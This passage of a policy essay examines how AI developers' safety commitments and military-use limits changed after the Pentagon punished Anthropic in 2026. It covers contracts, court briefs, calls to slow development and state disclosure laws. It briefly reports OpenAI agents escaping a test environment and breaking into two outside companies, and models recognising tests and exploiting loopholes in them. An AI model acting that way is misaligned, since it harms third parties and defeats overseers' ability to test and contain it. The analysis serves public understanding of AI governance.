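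Another flaw in the old policy fits this reading. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a ruinous pause. Karnofsky said he had felt that pressure, although he did not think it had led the company to make any unreasonable judgements. Removing the threat of a forced pause should make it easier to report a danger honestly, but also to release the model anyway. Williams and Freund think the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

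Critics have mostly attributed the change to Anthropic's ambition rather than to pressure from the Pentagon. When the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin challenged Anthropic's record in October 2026, he listed version 3.0 of the policy alongside the company's in-house chip team and $500 billion of computing deals. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

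### Earlier retreats, before anyone was punished

Other developers had weakened comparable promises a year earlier. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It had made that pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, cited global competition over AI to explain the change. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

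Google's pledge covered the same subjects as the limits Anthropic later defended, and Google dropped it even though no one had publicly threatened the company. Google had an obvious commercial reason, since the Pentagon was becoming a large customer for AI. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic got its contract with both limits in place, so Google may not have needed to drop its pledge to win one, though it could hardly have known that when it made the decision in February.

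OpenAI's April 2025 clause is closer to version 3.0. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is much the same as in Anthropic's old footnote. Together, the two clauses also gave each company less reason to rely on the other, because either could relax its safeguards once a competitor had done so.

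These cases show that developers retreat from safety promises even when they haven't been punished, so punishment isn't needed to explain version 3.0. They are less useful for separating the effects of competition from those of the wider political climate. Both changes came within three months of Trump's return to office, when companies could already see that the new administration cared more about winning an AI race than about regulating it.

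Anthropic was already loosening its safety commitments while Biden was president. In October 2024 it broadened its escape clause to cover careless rivals. The 2023 version had applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval for comprehensive testing from three months to six, because the shorter one had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. That month a critic published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, nine months before the ultimatum. Version 3.0 loosened the commitments much further than any of these changes.

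### What the public record leaves open

The Pentagon dispute could still have affected the final weeks of work on the policy. Anthropic might have published sooner to get the bad news out before a confrontation, or cut a passage it thought would provoke officials. Dated drafts or board papers could show whether the dispute led Anthropic to remove the pause. If a draft from the summer of 2025 already lacked the pause, that would rule out the dispute. If drafts still included it in January, when Hegseth ordered the any-lawful-use term into every AI contract, the political explanation would look much stronger.

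It is also unclear how firmly competition prevented Anthropic from pausing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent restraint as voluntary, and no clause like the one in version 2.2 required it. Anthropic could evidently still choose to delay some releases despite competition, but it was no longer willing to tell outsiders in advance when it would have to stop.

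## What developers signed and said after the punishment

Between February and April 2026, Anthropic's largest rivals agreed to let the US military use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Later in the year, people at those companies and at Anthropic talked more openly about the dangers of building stronger models, and many asked for the government's help in slowing down. Companies would behave roughly this way if they had learned from the punishment only to stop telling the military what to do, but also if they simply wanted Pentagon contracts and were becoming alarmed by their own models.

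### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the government had punished anyone. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February, four days before the penalties, that xAI had signed an agreement covering classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. A Defense official confirmed the deal but xAI did not respond to questions, so outsiders know about the terms only from officials and unnamed sources. The company probably had few limits to give up. Its founder, Elon Musk, had attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approaches to safety, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

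OpenAI seemed less willing. On the day of the xAI report, one source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They reached one on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

The next day OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The post listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits. But the contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and it bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department stopped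 requiring human control, that clause would forbid little.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published extract, however, the only dated policy is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence containing the prohibition doesn't mention it. Other clauses may settle the point. As further safeguards, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't cover. That is a reasonable argument about drones, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

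The deal led to boycotts of ChatGPT and dissent among OpenAI's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

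The sentence about purchased data could be the most important limit in the contract. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, so a ban on unlawful surveillance alone would not stop them. Anthropic's talks may have failed over the same practice. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic memo that attributed the failure to the company's refusal to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". If the memo is right, the Pentagon accepted a public limit from OpenAI very similar to the one it had refused from Anthropic, three days after punishing Anthropic. The new wording could still be disputed, because it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance and begins with "consistent with applicable laws".

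This concession fits fairly well with Judge Lin's view that officials objected mainly to Anthropic's publicity. It does not rule out the appeals court's view, because OpenAI had already signed the any-lawful-use term that Anthropic refused.

Google signed an amendment to its Pentagon contract on 27 April, which it confirmed to Bloomberg for *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The terms come from a leak to The Information, summarised in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Under those terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans without proper human supervision, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and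 filters when the government asks.

Experts told Nolan that the "should not" wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, did seem to guarantee something about surveillance. He read the clause on filters as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is public and that its unpublished clauses could undo the published ones.

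| Developer | Date of deal | Limits on surveillance and weapons | How outsiders know | Known amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February | None known | Officials and unnamed sources | None |
| OpenAI | 27 February | Some binding wording, mostly tied to existing law | The company published extracts | Stricter surveillance clause on 2 March |
| Google | 27 April | A statement of what the AI "should not be used for" | A leak, with partial confirmation from the company | None |

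On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. The Pentagon said the AI was for "lawful operational use", DW reported. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some companies were still finalising the details. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, said it was irresponsible to rely on one partner, and that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

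### Whether the punishment made them sign

Most of these companies would probably have signed even if the Pentagon had not punished anyone for refusing. Hegseth's January memorandum required an any-lawful-use term in every AI contract, so a developer that wanted classified work had to accept it. A senior official told Axios on 19 February that the administration was confident Google and OpenAI would agree, although other sources thought this was far from settled. Google had dropped its own pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier.

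OpenAI's timing is more suggestive of fear, since it went from "not close" to a signed deal in four days. But opportunity could also explain the speed. The Pentagon was about to lose its only supplier of AI for classified systems and had approached OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", which may have led to a faster and better deal. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the department and the AI companies, and that it had asked the government to offer all of them the same terms and to resolve matters with Anthropic. This openly stated political motive reads more like peacemaking than fear, though a company afraid of retaliation would probably have said the same.

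The punishment made refusal more expensive. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with each developer were worth up to $200 million, while Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions. Suppose another developer would lose $2 billion from similar treatment and put the chance of it at 10%. Its expected loss would be $200 million, as much as the whole agreement, so refusing would cost it twice as much as losing the agreement alone. Nolan writes that Google can defend its deal by arguing that refusing the language could bring "significant legal and business risks". Those risks may well have influenced Google's lawyers, but Nolan is describing an argument the company could make, and Google did not respond to her questions.

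Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, but growing fear may not explain the difference. By late April, Lin had blocked most of the measures against Anthropic, so the danger had arguably shrunk. Google also faced less pressure to ask for stronger terms. About a thousand people signed a protest letter, but an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal and that an internal memo on military work did not explicitly acknowledge the deal. The researcher suspected that, after the anger at OpenAI, Google was hoping "people have moved on". A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said the company had since closed many of the mailing lists that staff once used to organise.

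The punishment may therefore have hurried OpenAI and discouraged Google from holding out, while the contract rule had the larger effect. A better test would be a developer that refused the term quietly and lost only the contract, but no such case is publicly known.

### What the court briefs say about fear

Several groups told the courts that the punishment would frighten other companies. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations warned the appeals court in April that the Pentagon had introduced "a new and unbounded risk" into every company's decision about federal business. They wrote that their members would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth it. Microsoft (2026) had made a similar argument in San Francisco in March, that contractors would have to plan for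 the possibility that officials could use supply chain designations to win contract disputes.

These briefs are advocacy, and the companies behind them had money at stake. Microsoft builds Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon, and some of the associations' members said that replacing Claude would take at least six months. The two briefs are also not fully independent of each other, since the same law firm, Crowell & Moring, wrote both, with two lawyers in common.

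The industry briefs predict that companies will be deterred from selling to the Pentagon. A company that stops selling to the Pentagon loses revenue but can keep its safety limits, and it might defend them more freely with less federal business to lose. But nine days after the associations filed their brief, eight technology companies had agreed to expand their classified work. The associations wrote that their members want to exercise their right to free speech without unlawful government interference, but they gave no example of a company that had dropped or softened a safety promise.

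Microsoft told the court in its brief that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". By early May, Nolan reports, it had accepted contract terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. As suggested earlier, a cautious lawyer would let a developer argue for limits as long as it signed the any-lawful-use term, and Microsoft did roughly that. Its stated limit on weapons is much narrower than Anthropic's, because a drone could choose its own targets without starting a war.

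A brief from 37 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, comes closer to the subject of safety promises. "By silencing one lab, the government reduces the industry's potential to innovate solutions," they wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*. They also worried about harm to "public debate on the risks and benefits of AI", according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026). The brief describes how citizens under AI surveillance start to censor themselves once they know they could be watched, even if nobody has punished them, and this description would apply equally to AI companies after February.

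The punishment evidently didn't silence the 37 people who signed the brief. One of them, Irpan, had considered whether signing might damage a future career and expected little harm. But the brief can't show how common such fear was, because anyone too frightened to sign is missing from it. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse government requests for the uses Anthropic had ruled out. The employees acted in a personal capacity, whereas Microsoft filed in its own name. Caution may explain why OpenAI and Google left this to their staff, but they also had less commercial reason than Microsoft to help Anthropic, their competitor.

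### Calls to slow down

On 4 June, while it was still fighting the government in court, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, AI development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company made the call because AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Eight days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline. If Anthropic saw a connection between its call and the controls, that didn't stop Dario Amodei from signing another public appeal within a month of the controls ending.

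Critics had other explanations for the June call. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A company in that position might want to look responsible to investors or want its rivals to slow down. The warning could still be true, but these motives make it weaker evidence of courage.

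The July appeal followed an accident in which OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI disclosed the accident on 21 July. Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Until then, he had been a leading advocate of moving fast.

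A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives signed as well as researchers.

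Employees were much more likely to sign the letter at Anthropic, the company the government had punished. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. xAI was conspicuously absent. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and are rough, but the gap is large. It probably reflects who chooses to work at Anthropic more than anything the government did. Without a similar letter from before February, nobody can tell whether fear kept some people at OpenAI and Google from signing.

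Signing the letter was also fairly safe. The employees did not criticise any official or tell any customer what to do. They asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which Mowshowitz distinguishes from slowing down now. They also asked the government to take part, and an administration that disliked the idea could ignore it.

In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Musk joined even though xAI had been absent in July. Speaking together made it harder for officials to single out one company, though it also drew the antitrust suit described earlier. Because speaking had become easier for everyone by September, an insincere leader could have joined too, so the call reveals little about which of the four would make sacrifices for safety.

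### Anthropic's delay and its critics

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay announcing that Anthropic would delay training its next model. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

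Anthropic acted without waiting for a law, but its own commitments are less demanding than those Amodei wants the law to impose. It is delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research can continue. It is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before using new models for research into more capable AI. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, although the legal wait would apply only after a large jump in ability. The February version of Anthropic's policy similarly separated what the company would do alone from what it thought everyone should do.

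Axios reported in December that David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same accusation before. It fits the proposed law better than it fits a delay that burdens only Anthropic.

Other critics thought the delay was too small to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The low estimate is consistent with the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level arrives in a country or the world. By that definition, one company's delay achieves little while its competitors carry on, and Anthropic's own smaller experiments will also continue.

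If the forecast is right, the delay is a weak safety measure. It is still some evidence against deterrence, because nine months after the penalties, Amodei publicly committed the company to specific periods of delay in the same essay where he asked the government to regulate. But the delay probably carried little political risk. Officials had punished Anthropic for withholding something from the military, and starting a training run in January instead of December would not withhold anything they had asked for.

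### Which promises shrank and which grew

Sorting these acts by the four kinds of statement in the opening section gives an uneven picture.

Restrictions on military use shrank across the industry, though not at every step. Before February, the only model on the most sensitive systems came with two firm limits. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other suppliers, on terms that mostly restated the law or expressed an intention. The exception is OpenAI's surveillance clause, which was added after customers and staff complained. OpenAI and Google had not been doing classified work, so they did not give up limits they had previously enforced on it. But they did agree to sell without the standard restrictions that ordinary users face, which Reuters says the Pentagon had been pressing developers to drop. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* called the any-lawful-use demand "highly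 unusual language", but by the summer it was normal for the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

**Limits on training and release** grew a little, more in practice than in writing. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in. Anthropic added its six-week delay and 14-day wait, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Altman described OpenAI's pause after it happened, and Anthropic announced its measures in an essay, so neither company is bound to do the same next time, as it would be under a safety framework.

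OpenAI published contract wording within a day of signing and took questions from the public, which The Decoder attributes to the backlash. Google disclosed very little about a weaker contract. Fear of officials does not easily explain this difference, because OpenAI was negotiating at the height of the dispute and had at least as much reason as Google to keep quiet. The companies seem to have responded more to how many customers and employees were watching.

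**Advocacy** by developers' leaders and staff grew most. Within six months, an appeal by one company was followed by a joint appeal from its main competitors, and then by a draft of what a law should contain.

This is roughly what one would expect if the punishment had made developers less willing to restrict a government customer but no less willing to warn about AI in general. But other things changed at the same time. The Pentagon started to demand the any-lawful-use term from everyone, which would have reduced usage restrictions even without a threat. Models became more capable, and some broke into other companies' systems, which gave developers new reasons to speak. Without the punishment, developers might have spoken earlier or criticized the administration more sharply, and a count of public statements can't measure criticism that nobody wrote.

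### Whether defiance paid

After OpenAI signed its deal, users rallied behind Anthropic and made Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, The Decoder reported. It is unclear whether the downloads led to lasting revenue. Most of the losses Anthropic described in court involved business customers, who had more reason than app users to worry about the government.

There is little evidence on whether Anthropic gained staff from the dispute. At least one senior OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her resignation was a loss for OpenAI, but it helped Anthropic only if she or others like her moved there, and no hiring figures show that they did.

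Anthropic's standing rose in some circles. Twenty-two former senior military leaders and officials supported it in court, including Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA. So did civil liberties groups from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the libertarian Cato Institute. Investors in general seem not to have been deterred, given the company's reported valuation of almost $1 trillion in June, but 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The valuation can't be credited to Anthropic's defiance, since investors were paying mainly for its models and expected growth, and it might have been higher without the dispute.

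OpenAI's experience is more useful to a developer deciding whether to refuse, because it shows that agreeing to the Pentagon's terms could also hurt a company. The boycotts, the resignation and Altman's apology all followed within days. The backlash was smaller when Google accepted weaker terms two months later. The protests came mostly from its own staff, and Google could point out that several other companies had already signed. Public anger therefore protected usage restrictions best when only one company was abandoning them.

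Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which has powerful hacking abilities, even after the ban. A developer whose model officials could easily replace would have less protection than Anthropic had if it refused.

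## What outsiders lose when promises become vague or private, and what could prevent it

The public knows roughly what Google agreed with the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons because someone leaked the terms. Without the leak, Google could have broken or renegotiated them without outsiders noticing. When a promise is public but vague, outsiders can't show that the company broke it. Several laws now require developers to publish their safety frameworks, which helps with both problems. But those laws mostly don't cover limits on military use, the kind of promise that got Anthropic into trouble.

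### From a promise to a consequence

To hold a company to a promise, outsiders have to know what it promised, check what it did, establish that it broke the promise, and impose a consequence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a similar account by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which a competent body can observe a company's conduct, make the company justify that conduct, and penalise the company. The justification matters because a missed target is not always a broken promise. The wording may have allowed the miss, or somebody else may have been at fault.

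Rost rates US regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, and can withdraw its approval. Rost gives a lower rating to software that predicts reoffending for American courts, partly because trade secrecy keeps its method from the defendants it affects. These ratings are one person's judgements, but the medical example is useful because the reviewers and the public don't need to see the same information.

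Even full access to an advanced AI model may not be enough to check its safety. Bengio and colleagues warn in the International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore keep a promise to test a model, publish the results honestly, and still miss a dangerous ability. Outsiders would know that the developer had kept its promise without knowing whether the model was safe.

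### One promise in three versions

Suppose a developer promises that an outside laboratory will spend at least 20 working days testing each new flagship model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It also promises to publish the laboratory's summary, with dates. It then falls behind schedule, gives the laboratory eight days, and releases the model.

If the promise is public, anyone can compare eight days with 20. Leaving out the summary or the dates would itself be a breach. The developer might argue that the model was only an update to an old one, but it would have to do so in public, where customers, journalists and perhaps a state attorney general could judge the claim.

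Suppose the developer had published only this commitment: "We work with external experts, as appropriate, to assess serious risks before major releases." Eight days of testing would meet it, and so might an afternoon on the phone with one biologist. Even readers who knew exactly what the company did might be unable to show that it broke the commitment.

In the third version, the developer makes the precise 20-day promise in a confidential letter to a government agency. The agency knows what to check and can ask the laboratory for its dates. But it can also accept eight days instead, perhaps because officials want the model quickly, and nobody else will learn of the promise, the breach or the waiver.

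A numerical example shows why these failures need different remedies. In the earlier example, an uncommitted developer gave up 8 by keeping its promise. If it would lose 20 when a breach is proven and punished, it will keep its promise only when the chance of punishment is above 40%. That chance is the product of the chances at each step. The figures below are illustrative and assume that somebody able to act knows about the promise in all three cases.

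| Version | Can check | Can show a breach | Imposes a penalty | Overall chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and public | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 10.1 |
| Vague and public | 80% | 10% | 70% | 6% | 1.1 |
| Precise and confidential | 90% | 90% | 30% | 24% | 4.9 |

Only the precise public promise is worth keeping for this developer. Stricter enforcement would do little to make it keep the vague one, because even if a penalty followed every proven breach, the expected loss from breaking that promise would rise only to 1.6. Whether it keeps the confidential promise depends mostly on the agency. If the agency punished half of the breaches it could prove, the expected loss would reach 8.1, just enough to make the developer keep its word.

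Usage restrictions are harder to check than this example suggests, because it is the customer who would break them. Anthropic's two limits were public and fairly precise, but no one outside the government, including the company, could have checked whether the Pentagon followed them.

### Who can see a private promise

The developer, the customer and their lawyers can read the full text of an unpublished contract. Everyone else has to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a voluntary disclosure such as OpenAI's, and a published extract may leave out a clause that changes its meaning.

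Developers also let governments test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to this with the US AI Safety Institute by 2024, and the classified early-access framework of 2026 extends the practice. Officials may learn a lot from these tests, but the public learns only what they or the company choose to publish. The government may also be a customer that wants the model without delay.

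Some laws also create private channels. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the Legislature changed this. Outsiders have the least information of their own about internal use, since they can't try a model that a company has not released.

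Zhu notes that companies signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to give the European AI Office every update to their safety frameworks. The office should therefore be able to compare versions even after a company has taken the old ones off its website. Outside researchers can do that only if they saved copies.

Outside evaluators often see unreleased models and internal records under non-disclosure terms that determine what they may publish. An evaluator that finds a broken promise may be free to tell the company but not its customers. It may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings if it needs the company's permission for its next test.

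Employees can see more than any of these groups, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. It does not list journalists or independent evaluators, and lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed. A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law may therefore not protect an employee who reports that the company has quietly dropped a confidential promise to a customer, unless the change creates such a danger.

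### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to politics. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

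The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak was told he was fired for communicating with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

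EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, and the public evidence probably supports no more than that. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. It may have been something any company would protect, such as a security weakness, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in, so OpenAI was not simply refusing to let outsiders examine it.

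Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in third-party safety monitors. If evaluators learn less from OpenAI's staff in 2027, the dismissals will be a more obvious explanation than fear of the government, which neither side mentioned.

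### What privacy can protect

OpenAI's stated concern about sensitive information is generally reasonable. Publishing a detailed list of questions that get past a biological weapons filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop, and fully describing how a company guards its model weights would help thieves. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and an investigator may be able to recover it.

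Confidentiality can also make companies more honest. A developer that had to publish all its internal risk assessments would write them with lawsuits and headlines in mind, especially now that states are suing OpenAI over its public claims. A private summary can include the doubts that lawyers would cut from a public one. But outsiders can't confirm this, and a company can mislead a regulator in private. The medical device system suggests a workable division, in which experts see the confidential evidence and the public sees the experts' decision and reasons.

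The hardest case is a limit that a government would tolerate only in private. In the earlier example, a committed developer facing a 50% chance of punishment would promise only in private. If an unpublished clause stops an agency from using a model for mass surveillance, it protects people even if they don't know about it. Such a clause is conceivable, since Judge Lin thought officials might have quietly made a deal with Anthropic.

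If a developer gives up a private limit, the people it protects can't object. The limit also has to survive each new contract, chief executive and administration without help from public opinion. Publicity can sometimes strengthen a limit. For example, the public backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon contract seems to have strengthened the contract's surveillance clause.

### Laws that require publication

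A government can punish a voluntary promise as an act of defiance, but it is much harder to treat a document that way when the law requires every large company to publish one. SB 53 imposes such a requirement on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. It must also follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a report when it releases a new model.

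California's law protects developers from retaliation mainly by requiring all the large ones to publish. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have to publish, officials would find it odd to punish one of them for doing so. The fine alone is too small to outweigh the threat of retaliation. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the original bill, and a large developer might expect to lose far more than that to retaliation.

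SB 53 leaves the wording mostly to the developer, which has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The vague sentence about external experts might well satisfy the part on outside testing. A precise promise is riskier because the developer has to comply with its own framework. The law excuses false statements made in good faith and with good reason, but that exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A company that gave its laboratory 19 days by mistake could therefore be in breach, while one that promised only "appropriate" testing would face little risk.

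New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with California's and with a draft federal bill. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The main addition is in Illinois, which was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

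| Measure | Independent audit | Maximum penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly, starting in 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |
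| Federal FRONTIER bill | Yearly, with continuing assessment of the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day | In committee in September 2026 |

An auditor can check how many days a company spent on testing even if the company never publishes the number. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with what it promised, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Customers who find a breach would have to persuade that office to act.

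The EU code is less exposed to American politics, since neither the president nor Congress can repeal it. Any developer that sells in Europe has a reason to keep a detailed framework even if the US government becomes more hostile. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, and it requires them to report updates to the AI Office, not to the public.

These laws do little for usage restrictions on the military. SB 53 requires a developer to publish only "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use, so a developer could probably publish a ban on mass surveillance that applies to ordinary customers without mentioning an exemption for the Pentagon. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, an exclusion that the California Assembly lists among the amendments to the bill. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, does not apply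 to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### If Congress overrides the states

Federal preemption is when a law passed by Congress displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have seriously weakened accountability, because publishing a framework would have become voluntary again in the United States, and it is easier to punish a company for a voluntary act than for one the law requires.

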